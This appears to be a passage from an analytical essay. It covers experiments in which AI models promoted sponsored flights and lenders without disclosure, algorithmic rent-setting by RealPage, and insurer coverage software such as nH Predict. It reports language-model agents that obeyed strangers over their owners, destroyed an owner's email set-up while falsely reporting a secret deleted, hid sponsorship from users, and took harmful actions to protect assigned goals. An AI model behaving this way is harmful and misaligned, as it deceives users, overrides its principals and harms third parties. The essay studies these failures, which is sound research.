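Claude Opus 4.5 protected travellers' money better than the other four models, but it almost never disclosed when a flight it mentioned was sponsored. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's rule against deceiving users. Wu and colleagues warn that such concealment could break US rules on deceptive advertising if a company deployed a model that did this. A buyer who compared models only on the prices of the flights they recommended would miss this problem.

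Two further tests did not involve flights. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote paid study services where the student would benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem, so the student had little need of a service, but several also promoted one, including Gemini 3 Pro in 31% of trials. In the other, the sponsors were predatory lenders, and GPT-5.1 recommended them in 71% of trials.

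### Hints and orders

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were told to favour sponsors, so the test shows only that they follow instructions, which is generally what people want them to do. The post also disputes that the cheapest flight is always best for the user, because a richer traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline.

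Random sponsorship partly answers the second point. Each airline was equally likely to be the sponsor, so a preference for Emirates over British Airways would cancel out over many trials. The first point is harder to dismiss. System prompts exist so that companies can direct a model, and a human travel agent whose employer mentioned a commission might also steer customers. Wu and colleagues did not test human agents, so their results can't show whether a model is easier to turn against a customer than a person is.

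The models do not seem to be simply obeying instructions. Wu and colleagues tried three firmer prompts, which told the model to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the direction they were told to, but not all the way. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight 3% to 50% of the time for one income group and 51% to 99% for the other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it less under every firmer prompt, including the one to serve only the company.

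Instruction-following explains neither of the last two results. They also matter to well-meaning buyers, since a travel company that wanted fair recommendations from GPT-5.1 could not have got them just by asking in the system prompt. It would have had to test the model or leave the sponsors out of the prompt.

The newest models in the flight test came out in late 2025, and later tests have had mixed results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. The two highest rates, 81% and 73%, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026, so newer models had not necessarily improved. The payday loan results were worse than in the original experiment. The open-weight models promoted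 a lender to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The count relies on keywords, so it includes some warnings against the lenders, though a check of 30 answers put that error below 2%.

Maier and colleagues also show how easily grading errors can distort such percentages. They used a second language model to judge each answer, and in an early run it had too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned blanks, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when they had expected about 65%. Another error let the judge see the tested model's private reasoning. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge wrongly marked the model as having told the user about the sponsorship. Hidden sponsorship then seemed to occur in 3% of cases, against about 96% in the original. They fixed both errors, but either result could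 have been mistaken for a reassuring finding.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, found that a hint about the platform's interest did not lead a newer OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, to favor the sponsored product. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about her preferences, and a separate recommender, which did not know who the sponsor was, used her answer to choose between two products. With a neutral instruction, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Telling gpt-6-sol that the platform would benefit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, changed none of these choices. Explicitly ordering it to ask about the sponsor's strong point and omit the rival's raised the share to 70%, leaving 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

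An example with headphones shows how the explicit order works. The sponsored pair scores 10 out of 10 on comfort, and its cheaper rival scores 4. The two have equal battery life, but the rival is much better on another feature. The model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Of the two, the shopper truthfully picks comfort, so the recommender chooses the sponsored pair. But she cares most about the feature the model didn't ask about. On Li's scale, the sponsored pair is worth 0.525 to her and the rival 0.760. Another shopper who does care most about comfort would give the same answer, so nobody reading the conversation could tell which shopper got the pair that suits her less. A language model asked to judge 20 such recommendations found all of them consistent with the shopper's answers. When asked separately about the questions, it identified them as one-sided.

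Li's test is small and artificial, with 40 cases built from one template and invented preferences. It also gave the model less scope than the flight test, because the model could influence only the question. The test is therefore weak evidence that newer models resist sponsors, and somewhat better evidence that the wording of an instruction can decide the outcome.

Who delegates the task may also matter. Li cites a 2026 paper by Wadi and Ma that varies whom a shopping agent works for. According to its title, assigning such a role induces a bias towards sponsors. This would fit with research from Columbia Business School, in which agents shopping for a consumer chose products less often when the products were labelled "Sponsored".

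### What human buyers did

In these tests, researchers or software wrote everything the users said. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would take a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

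| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

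The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first made little difference on its own, and most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Hiding the attempt made the chatbot less persuasive but harder to detect.

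The choice of model made no significant difference in any of the chatbot conditions. The five models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had favoured the traveller more often than not when Wu and colleagues only hinted at a sponsor. The tasks differ, and steering someone towards a book is milder than doubling a traveller's fare. Still, a model's restraint after a hint may not predict how it will respond to an explicit order to persuade, which a buyer of the model is free to give.

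Salvi and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the chatbot changed people's choices, but it doesn't establish that the choices were bad for them. Sponsored books were picked at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. When the researchers offered participants $1 to give up the book they had chosen, between 30% and 39% kept it in every condition, with no significant differences. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

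The loss to sellers without sponsorship was more obvious. Their products, four-fifths of the catalogue, received 77.6% of choices on the search page but only 38.8% with the persuasive chatbot. In a real shop, this would have halved sales for their authors and publishers, who took no part in the conversations.

Users can sometimes defend themselves with a short request. When Maier and colleagues added about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) asking the flight assistant to begin with a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. A plausible reason is that recommending the more expensive flight is hard to justify once a table shows the two fares side by side. But the traveller has to know to ask for the table. Maier and colleagues also doubt that informed users or price-comparison sites would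 solve the payday-loan problem, which they think only safety training can address. And the defence only works for people who can type into the conversation, which excludes a passed-over airline or an interpreter waiting for next week's schedule.

### People outside the conversation

Nearly all of these experiments test conflicts between the company deploying a model and the model's user. Few measure what happens to a third party like Valerus. The tax task run by Köbis and colleagues comes closest, because cheating in it cost the Red Cross money. The models obeyed orders to cheat more often than human agents did.

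The same study also looked at the people giving the orders. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, and more than four in five of them chose a setting that produced cheating, without having to tell the program to lie. Similarly, an operations director can set a labour-cost target without asking anyone to cancel a colleague's evening. If the dial result carries over to such decisions, part of the harm to third parties would come from buyers who ask software to do things they would not do themselves, however obedient or scrupulous the model is.

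*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that seems at first to contradict the idea that agents serve their buyers. The study used six language-model agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each with a human owner. The agents had chat channels, email accounts and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

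The owner often lost out. Agents ran file commands for strangers unless the request looked plainly harmful. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded an entire email thread that contained it. When someone other than its owner asked another agent to protect a secret, it destroyed the owner's email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the data remained recoverable. An agent also published researchers' names without their consent. When one of them complained, it made larger and larger concessions, from removing names to deleting its memory and finally promising to leave the server.

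Shapira and colleagues trace these failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. A system prompt can name the owner, but a language model receives instructions and all other text in one stream and cannot verify who wrote which part. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

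A persistent stranger could get more out of these agents than their owners would have wanted, but most people whose rent, shifts or applications an agent handles never write to it, so they gain nothing from its readiness to please. The study doesn't show how common any of this is, because the researchers looked for individual failures and did not measure rates. The agents also sometimes resisted, for example by refusing to help forge emails.

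A more formal treatment comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired a list of goals with a list of harms, which ran from short delays to a hundred deaths. For each pair, a model had to either do the harm or give up the goal. They tested a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which dates from 2024. In the simplest version it answered with one letter, and they read off how strongly it leaned towards harm:

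D ≈ α + β_G·G + β_H·H

D is how strongly the model leans towards the harmful option, measured in log-odds. G is the importance of the goal, and H is the severity of the harm. The researchers estimated G and H from separate questions in which the model compared goals with other goals and harms with other harms. A more important goal raises D, and a more severe harm lowers it. Together, G and H explained more than half of the variation in D across conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

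The effects of the goal's importance and the harm's severity are additive, so a more important goal moves the model toward the harmful action by the same amount whether the harm is slight or grave. A buyer usually writes the goal, and outsiders suffer many of the harms. If other models behave similarly, a buyer could make harmful actions more likely by assigning a goal that the model treats as more important, without mentioning harm.

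Answering with a letter is a long way from running an office, so Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the same conflicts in invented workplaces. The added story made the model more likely to refuse. Having it act through a software tool, as agents do, made harmful actions more frequent than when it replied in ordinary text. Having it discover the conflict by searching a mailbox made them rarer. To explain the last result, they split the rate that safety tests usually report into two parts:

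harmful-action rate = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

In the mailbox, the rate of harm was low mostly because the model seldom reached a decision, and much less because it refused. A 4% rate of harm could mean that an agent reached a decision in every run and chose harm in 4% of them, or that it reached a decision in only 5% of runs and chose harm in 80% of those. In the second case, an agent with the same preferences that was better at reading its email would do harm far more often.

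## Rent-setting and tenant-screening software bought by landlords

Renters have no contact with the software that prices their apartments, and most laboratory tests leave out such outsiders. American landlords have bought rent-setting programs since the early 2000s, so economists can study the effects on renters by comparing buildings that used the programs with the many similar buildings that did not. The programs in these studies are statistical forecasting tools, not language models.

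RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest vendor. It sells to building owners and the companies that manage buildings for them. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that RealPage's products priced about 4.2 million homes in 2023, which is a tenth of all US rentals and over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments.

### From lease records to a daily rent

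Landlords already used other software to collect rent, log repairs and manage leases. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains its settlement with RealPage, describes how the company's main product, AI Revenue Management, and its predecessor, YieldStar, drew on those records. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts, and it came from competing landlords as well as the one who wanted a price. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew.

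RealPage has not published the calculation YieldStar uses to recommend rents. It told investors that the software combines forecasts of supply and demand with estimates of price elasticity (how many renters a higher rent would drive away) to find "optimal prices for each rental unit". Property managers received a new recommendation every day, on a screen that let them accept or review the rates. They reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommendations.

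RealPage says that landlords are free to change or ignore its prices, but the Justice Department alleged that the product's settings discouraged this. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the department alleged that RealPage pushed customers to switch on automatic acceptance, and that managers who rejected a price had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. The software also allegedly used competitors' data to set a price floor and ceiling, and could recommend a rent above the ceiling but never one below the floor. Once the target share of a floor plan's apartments had been let, a "sold-out" rule allegedly raised the recommended rent.

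Many managers who set rents themselves try, as a rule of thumb, to keep the building full, which can mean charging less than the most profitable rent. In a building with 100 apartments, renting 97 at $1,500 brings in $145,500 a month, while renting 95 at $1,550 brings in $147,250. Software designed to maximize revenue would choose the second option, so 95 households would pay $50 more a month and two would have to live elsewhere. The landlord needs no help from competitors to do this. In this case, the software is harder on renters than a human manager would be only because it is better at maximizing the landlord's revenue.

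### One landlord's profit and the group's

Pooling competitors' data makes possible rent increases that would lose money for a landlord acting alone. Suppose two similar buildings each have 100 tenants paying $1,500, and some empty apartments. If the first landlord raised her rent to $1,600, she would lose ten tenants, of whom six would move to the second building and four would leave the area. Her income would fall from $150,000 to $144,000, so she keeps the old rent. But the second landlord would have gained $9,000 from the six new tenants, so the increase would have raised their combined income by $3,000. If both landlords raise the rent to $1,600, those six tenants have no reason to move. Each building loses only four tenants and takes in $153,600, and the remaining tenants pay $100 more.

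Calder-Wang and Kim write the two possibilities as one objective for a landlord f:

Π_f + τ·Σ Π_g

Π_f is the landlord's own profit, and the sum is the total of the profits Π_g of the other landlords who use the same software. With τ = 0 the software maximises her profit alone, and with τ = 1 it maximises the group's. A higher τ gives more weight to rival landlords' profits at renters' expense, so making an objective count more people does not necessarily improve it.

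Shared data does not prove that τ is above zero. A program could use rivals' records only to forecast demand better and still price each building for its own owner. Nobody outside RealPage has been able to tell from its public documents whether its software does this or prices for its clients as a group. If it does price for the group, the group is large. The Justice Department treats a market that scores above 1,800 on a standard concentration index as highly concentrated. Apartment ownership scored below 80 in every city that Calder-Wang and Kim examined, but the use of pricing software scored nearly 3,000 in Seattle.

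### Rents in the slump and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used archived surveys, press releases and social media to find out when management companies adopted the software. They matched these dates to annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for a set of buildings that grew to 37,216 in 50 metropolitan areas by 2019. They compared buildings that had adopted the software with buildings of similar quality in the same area that never did.

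| Year | Adopters' rents against non-adopters' | Adopters' occupancy against non-adopters' |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.8% lower | 0.4 points higher (not significant) |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 points lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 points lower |

This comes closer than any laboratory study to comparing software with a person in the same job. On a $1,500 apartment, the software lowered the rent by $57 a month in 2009 and raised it by about $40 a month in 2015. Landlords gain by cutting rents quickly when apartments stand empty, and the software apparently detected the slump before human managers did. Its objective was the same in both years, but it matched tenants' interests only in 2009.

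The fall in rents in 2009 is good evidence that the software responds faster to the market, since landlords acting together would have kept rents up. The evidence that occupancy rose is weaker. A third version of the analysis, designed to address the possibility that adopters already differed from other landlords, shows even lower rents in 2009 but no gain in occupancy. Either a faster response to the market or coordination among landlords could explain the higher rents after 2012, because both would raise rents in a recovery.

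To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim examined how adopters' rents and occupancy changed as more of a neighbourhood's buildings used the same product. If the software only follows the market, both should rise or fall together. If it coordinates, rents should rise while occupancy falls, which is what they found. An increase in YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's buildings from zero to 100% was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower among its users. For Lease Rent Options, a rival product that RealPage bought in 2017, the figures were about 7% and 5.6 points. One product's share of a neighbourhood made no significant difference to the other's users. Rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could still produce this pattern.

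Their last test addresses costs. Using data from ten cities, they estimated that a 1% increase in rent costs a typical building 3.3% of its demand, while the same increase at every large building costs the group only 1.3%. From these estimates they worked out the mark-up η that each value of τ implies, and subtracted it from the actual rent p to get an implied running cost:

c = p − η(τ)

The test assumes a value for τ, the weight a landlord gives to other landlords' profits when setting rents. If that value is right, the unexplained part of a building's costs (c) should be unrelated to the number of similar buildings nearby, because a competitor down the road does not change the cost of running a boiler. For 2009 to 2017, a model in which landlords using the same product maximize their joint profit (τ = 1) fitted better than one in which each maximizes its own. The test found no significant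 coordination between users of different products.

### How much coordination costs renters

The two assumptions about profit imply mark-ups that differ by $25 a month per apartment in 2019, about 1.4% of the average rent. Across 4.2 million homes, the difference is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, though the paper rounds the annual figure up to $1.5 billion. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim lead with $53 instead. The $25 figure is better supported, because their model's $53 estimate assumes that RealPage coordinated all its customers after buying its rival, which the test for 2018 and 2019 did not confirm.

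The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated a higher figure in December 2024: $70 a month for each apartment priced by the software, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The estimate was over $100 a month in six large metropolitan areas. The Council calculated the mark-up that coordinated landlords would charge, given the software's share of each area, and subtracted the mark-up that independent landlords would charge. It assumed that landlords were coordinating and did not test for it. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes the elasticities from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, which put them at 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for the whole group. The 2026 version puts them at 3.26 and 1.30, so the same method would now give a different result. RealPage complained to Axios, in *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), that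 the Council had never contacted it.

Both estimates may be too low because they leave out apartments without the software, whose owners can charge more when their competitors do. They could also be too high if the demand estimates are wrong. Neither figure comes from overcharges observed on tenants' bills.

Average rent increases may also hide differences among renters. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reports that the increases appear to fall disproportionately on minority renters, though its conclusions depend on landlords actually coordinating. It also notes that a landlord doesn't have to tell a tenant that software recommended her rent, or that the recommendation reflects competitors' data.

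### The case for efficiency

Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers* (2025) reports that RealPage blames high rents on a housing shortage and says its software often recommends rent cuts. The Council also named the shortage as the root cause of high housing costs, but the software could still be adding a few percent to rents.

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, two of whom have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, offer a more technical defence in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. They accept a rent increase of about 1.5% as the best published estimate and argue that it is so small because buildings are nearly full. In the example above, the second landlord profits from the first one's rent increase only if he has empty apartments for the six tenants who would leave her building. If he has none, they cannot move there,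 and she can raise her rent without any coordination. American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026, so in their model the extra profit from coordination is tiny.

They also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord who sees that her competitor has vacancies will cut her price to win tenants, and the competitor will respond. Better forecasts have a similar effect, because a landlord who is less uncertain about demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty in case a richer tenant turns up.

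The two readings imply different vacancy rates. If the software mainly improved forecasts, buildings that use it should be fuller, and fuller still where more of their neighbours use it. Calder-Wang and Kim found the reverse in most years. The argument about full buildings still holds, but it affects only the size of the mark-up, and 1.5% of the rent on millions of homes is still a lot of money. On present evidence, the software seems to have had both effects, with faster pricing dominating in the slump and coordination adding a modest amount later. However, Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, and they never saw the algorithm.

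A third possibility is that landlords with better information charge more without colluding. In a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish this from collusion. They work out which running costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord acts independently, whatever information landlords share. If no plausible costs could explain rents that high, that would point to collusion, in which landlords keep rents up because they expect retaliation for cutting them.

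A programmer could have designed the software to maximize landlords' joint profit. But a demand model that ignores competitors could have the same coordinating effect by accident, since it would underestimate how many tenants will move to a competing building. A vendor has mixed incentives to correct such an error. High rent recommendations might put off new customers, but they also make the product look valuable to existing ones, and more than 96% of RealPage's customers renewed in 2019 and 2020.

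### The federal case

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. Prosecutors cited a landlord that began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, ProPublica reported. This example has no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of the software's effect.

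Under American law, a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects. Courts judge other arrangements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the judge in the tenants' case applied the rule of reason because landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly, kept some control over their prices and faced no punishment for deviating. The tenants would therefore have had to prove harm with evidence like the studies above, but the parties settled, so no court has ruled on that evidence.

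RealPage and the Justice Department settled in November 2025, and RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered whether to enter them as a judgment. Most of the terms concern data. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a new building lacks two years of records, RealPage may use records from another metropolitan area. It may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may treat states differently but not areas within a state, and future models must treat the whole country alike.

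The terms also require the software to let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above the ceiling, and the landlord must choose that percentage. Each landlord must configure automatic acceptance individually, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its prices. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. The terms last seven years, though the Justice Department can end them after four.

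The settlement does not change the software's goal of earning each landlord the most revenue. Common Dreams reported that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the deal a sham and told reporters that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He has a point if the coordination came from a demand model that ignores competitors, because removing the competitors' data would not correct the model. Doane and colleagues instead object that the settlement bans the current local data that would have made landlords compete harder. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, advises landlords that they can mostly carry on as before. The case for the settlement is that it makes deliberate coordination harder to carry out and easier to detect, since the Justice Department may now inspect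 the code.

The federal deal included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Renters got money from their own lawsuit. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented from a landlord using RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025.

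If coordination cost renters $25 a month on each of 4.2 million homes, it cost them about $8.9 billion over those 85 months. The fund is 4% of that, so the defendants' share of the harm (s in the call-centre example) would be about 0.04. This is rough because it applies an estimate for 2019 to the whole period and leaves out payments to states. If Doane and colleagues are right that the harm was much smaller, the share is much higher.

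Ten states that had joined the federal suit stayed out of the November settlement and have continued separately (Rico, 2025). Nine have since settled with the landlord LivCor for $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage has argued that its federal deal makes the states' remaining claims pointless, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes their request that the court reject that argument.

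### State and city bans

Legislators have meanwhile moved the legal risk from the vendor towards the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, lists 13 cities and counties with bans in force and a fourteenth, Rockville in Maryland, whose ban starts in January 2027. These are some of them:

| Place | In force since | What a landlord risks |
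|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Up to $1,000 per violation; each home and each month may count separately |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | $2,000 per violation, or three times the tenant's loss |
| Providence | May 2025 | Up to $500 a day per violation, in suits that only the city can bring |
| Seattle | July 2025 | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Portland, Oregon | February 2026 | For owners of 16 or more homes, $1,000 per violation or three times the loss, whichever is greater |

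San Francisco's ban, like several others, covers software that uses competitors' private data. It doesn't restrict the software's revenue goal, and a landlord may still buy a program that relies on her own records. The ban mainly changes her liability. If coordination earns her $25 a month on an apartment and the penalty is $1,000, it becomes unprofitable once the chance of a penalty is above 2.5%. Tenants also no longer have the expense of proving an anticompetitive effect on the whole rental market. In July and August 2026, tenants sued landlords under the new laws in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. These cases will probably depend on dates, because vendors have been changing their products, and a landlord may be able to show that her software had stopped using private data before the ban took effect.

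California and New York passed laws on rent-setting software in October 2025. New York's appears to restrict more than the data the software uses. As RealPage's complaint quotes it, the law stops owners from adjusting rents "based on recommendations from a software, data analytics services, or algorithmic device". The law firm Patterson Belknap reports that RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the ban violates its right to free speech, and the challenge was still under way in 2026. A ban on following recommendations would stop coordination whatever its cause, but it could also prevent the quick rent cuts that helped tenants in 2009.

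### Screening applicants

Landlords also buy software to help decide which applicants to accept. It typically turns an applicant's credit and rental records into a score. The landlord chooses the product and sets the minimum score.

Such a score can mislead a landlord when someone else will pay most of the rent. Suppose an apartment costs $1,600 a month and the applicant has a housing voucher, a public subsidy that will pay the landlord $1,200 of it, leaving her to pay $400. Because of old credit-card debts, the software estimates a 20% chance that she will miss a payment. If the software treats her as liable for the full rent, the landlord's expected loss is $320 a month. If it counts the voucher, the expected loss is $80, and probably less, since $400 is easier to find than $1,600. Even if the estimate of her reliability is accurate, the landlord may turn her down for a risk that the public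 agency has mostly removed.

This mistake also hurts the landlord, who loses a good tenant and is unlikely to find out. He notices when a tenant stops paying, but he can't see whether an applicant he rejected would have paid, and in a tight market somebody else soon takes the apartment. He may therefore complain to the vendor only about bad tenants who passed, and a vendor that responds to those complaints would make the score stricter.

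The applicant would gain most from a better score, but she cannot choose the software that produces it. She could pay for her own report that counts her housing voucher, but the landlord could ignore it.

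## Coverage-decision software bought by health insurers

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal, which a rejected rental applicant usually cannot. But she has no more say than the applicant in choosing the software, which her insurer selects and an outside company may run. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health-policy research group, notes that many insurers hire technology firms to make coverage decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans.

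Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount per member, and the insurer pays for the care. An insurer that spends less on care can therefore keep more of the money, within federal limits. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), these plans had 33 million members in 2024. Almost all members need the insurer's advance approval, known as prior authorization, for some services.

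### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a hospital wants to send a woman with a broken hip to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Its staff send the insurer her diagnosis, medical notes and the proposed treatment. The insurer's software either checks these against coverage rules or predicts how much care she will need. If the request fits, the software may approve it immediately. If not, it passes the request to a nurse or doctor, who can approve it, ask for more documents or deny it. The patient or her doctor can then appeal, first to the insurer and later to outside reviewers. While she waits, she may stay in hospital, go home without the care or pay for it herself.

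A fast approval benefits both the patient and the insurer. The main risk to the patient comes when the software flags her request and the human reviewer has little time to disagree. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials over two months. Cigna said this process covered routine claims after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from getting care. Even so, nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature on a denial does not show that a doctor made the decision.

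### nH Predict and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The best-known of these tools is nH Predict, a statistical program that predates language-model agents. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of earlier patients to predict how long she will need post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) and when she should be ready to leave. naviHealth developed the program. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for over $1 billion, so it owns the vendor of software it also buys.

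An accurate prediction of how long a patient will stay can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose the program predicts 17 days because half of similar patients left by day 17. The other half stayed longer, and many of them presumably had reasons to. If the insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, it would cut half of the stays short. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Staff could meet the goal on average by offsetting long stays with short ones, but they would still have a reason to resist every extension.

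The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company illegally used AI in place of medical professionals and overrode patients' own doctors. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care while he still needed it, and his family paid for the rest. UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as a guide to the care a patient may need, and coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. The dispute is therefore largely about what reviewers did when a patient's doctor disagreed with the predicted date.

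No court has decided this yet. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claim relies on documents in which UnitedHealth told members that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The patients may therefore win by showing that the company broke this promise, without proving that the software was inaccurate.

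In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents. HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the documents cover how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. They would be direct evidence of the algorithm's objective, which outsiders have had to infer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until September 2026 to submit their expert evidence for a class action. UnitedHealth has also asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The patients objected in an August 2026 memorandum that the request came more than a year late.

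### Denials of care after a hospital stay

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered about 60% of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review process. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied these requests at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

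The figures show that insurers targeted an expensive kind of care, but they don't show how much of the change was due to software. Insurers could pause prior authorization during the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point. Requests for nursing-home stays may also be doubtful more often than requests for other care. A better test would compare similar patients at insurers with and without the tool, as Calder-Wang and Kim did for apartment buildings. The Senate figures mostly cover requests to begin care, while the best-known allegations about nH Predict concern insurers ending it.

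UnitedHealth's position looks different again when the data cover all kinds of care. KFF found that it denied the highest share of requests among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. But it also required approval less often than most. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of denials per member:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
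| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth, Humana and Elevance issued almost the same number of denials per member. An insurer that requires approval only for doubtful treatments will deny a larger share of requests. A high denial rate is therefore weak evidence of unusually harsh software. The per-member totals do not rule out that nH Predict increased nursing-home denials, because an increase could be hidden among millions of decisions about scans and surgery.

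### The claim of a 90% error rate

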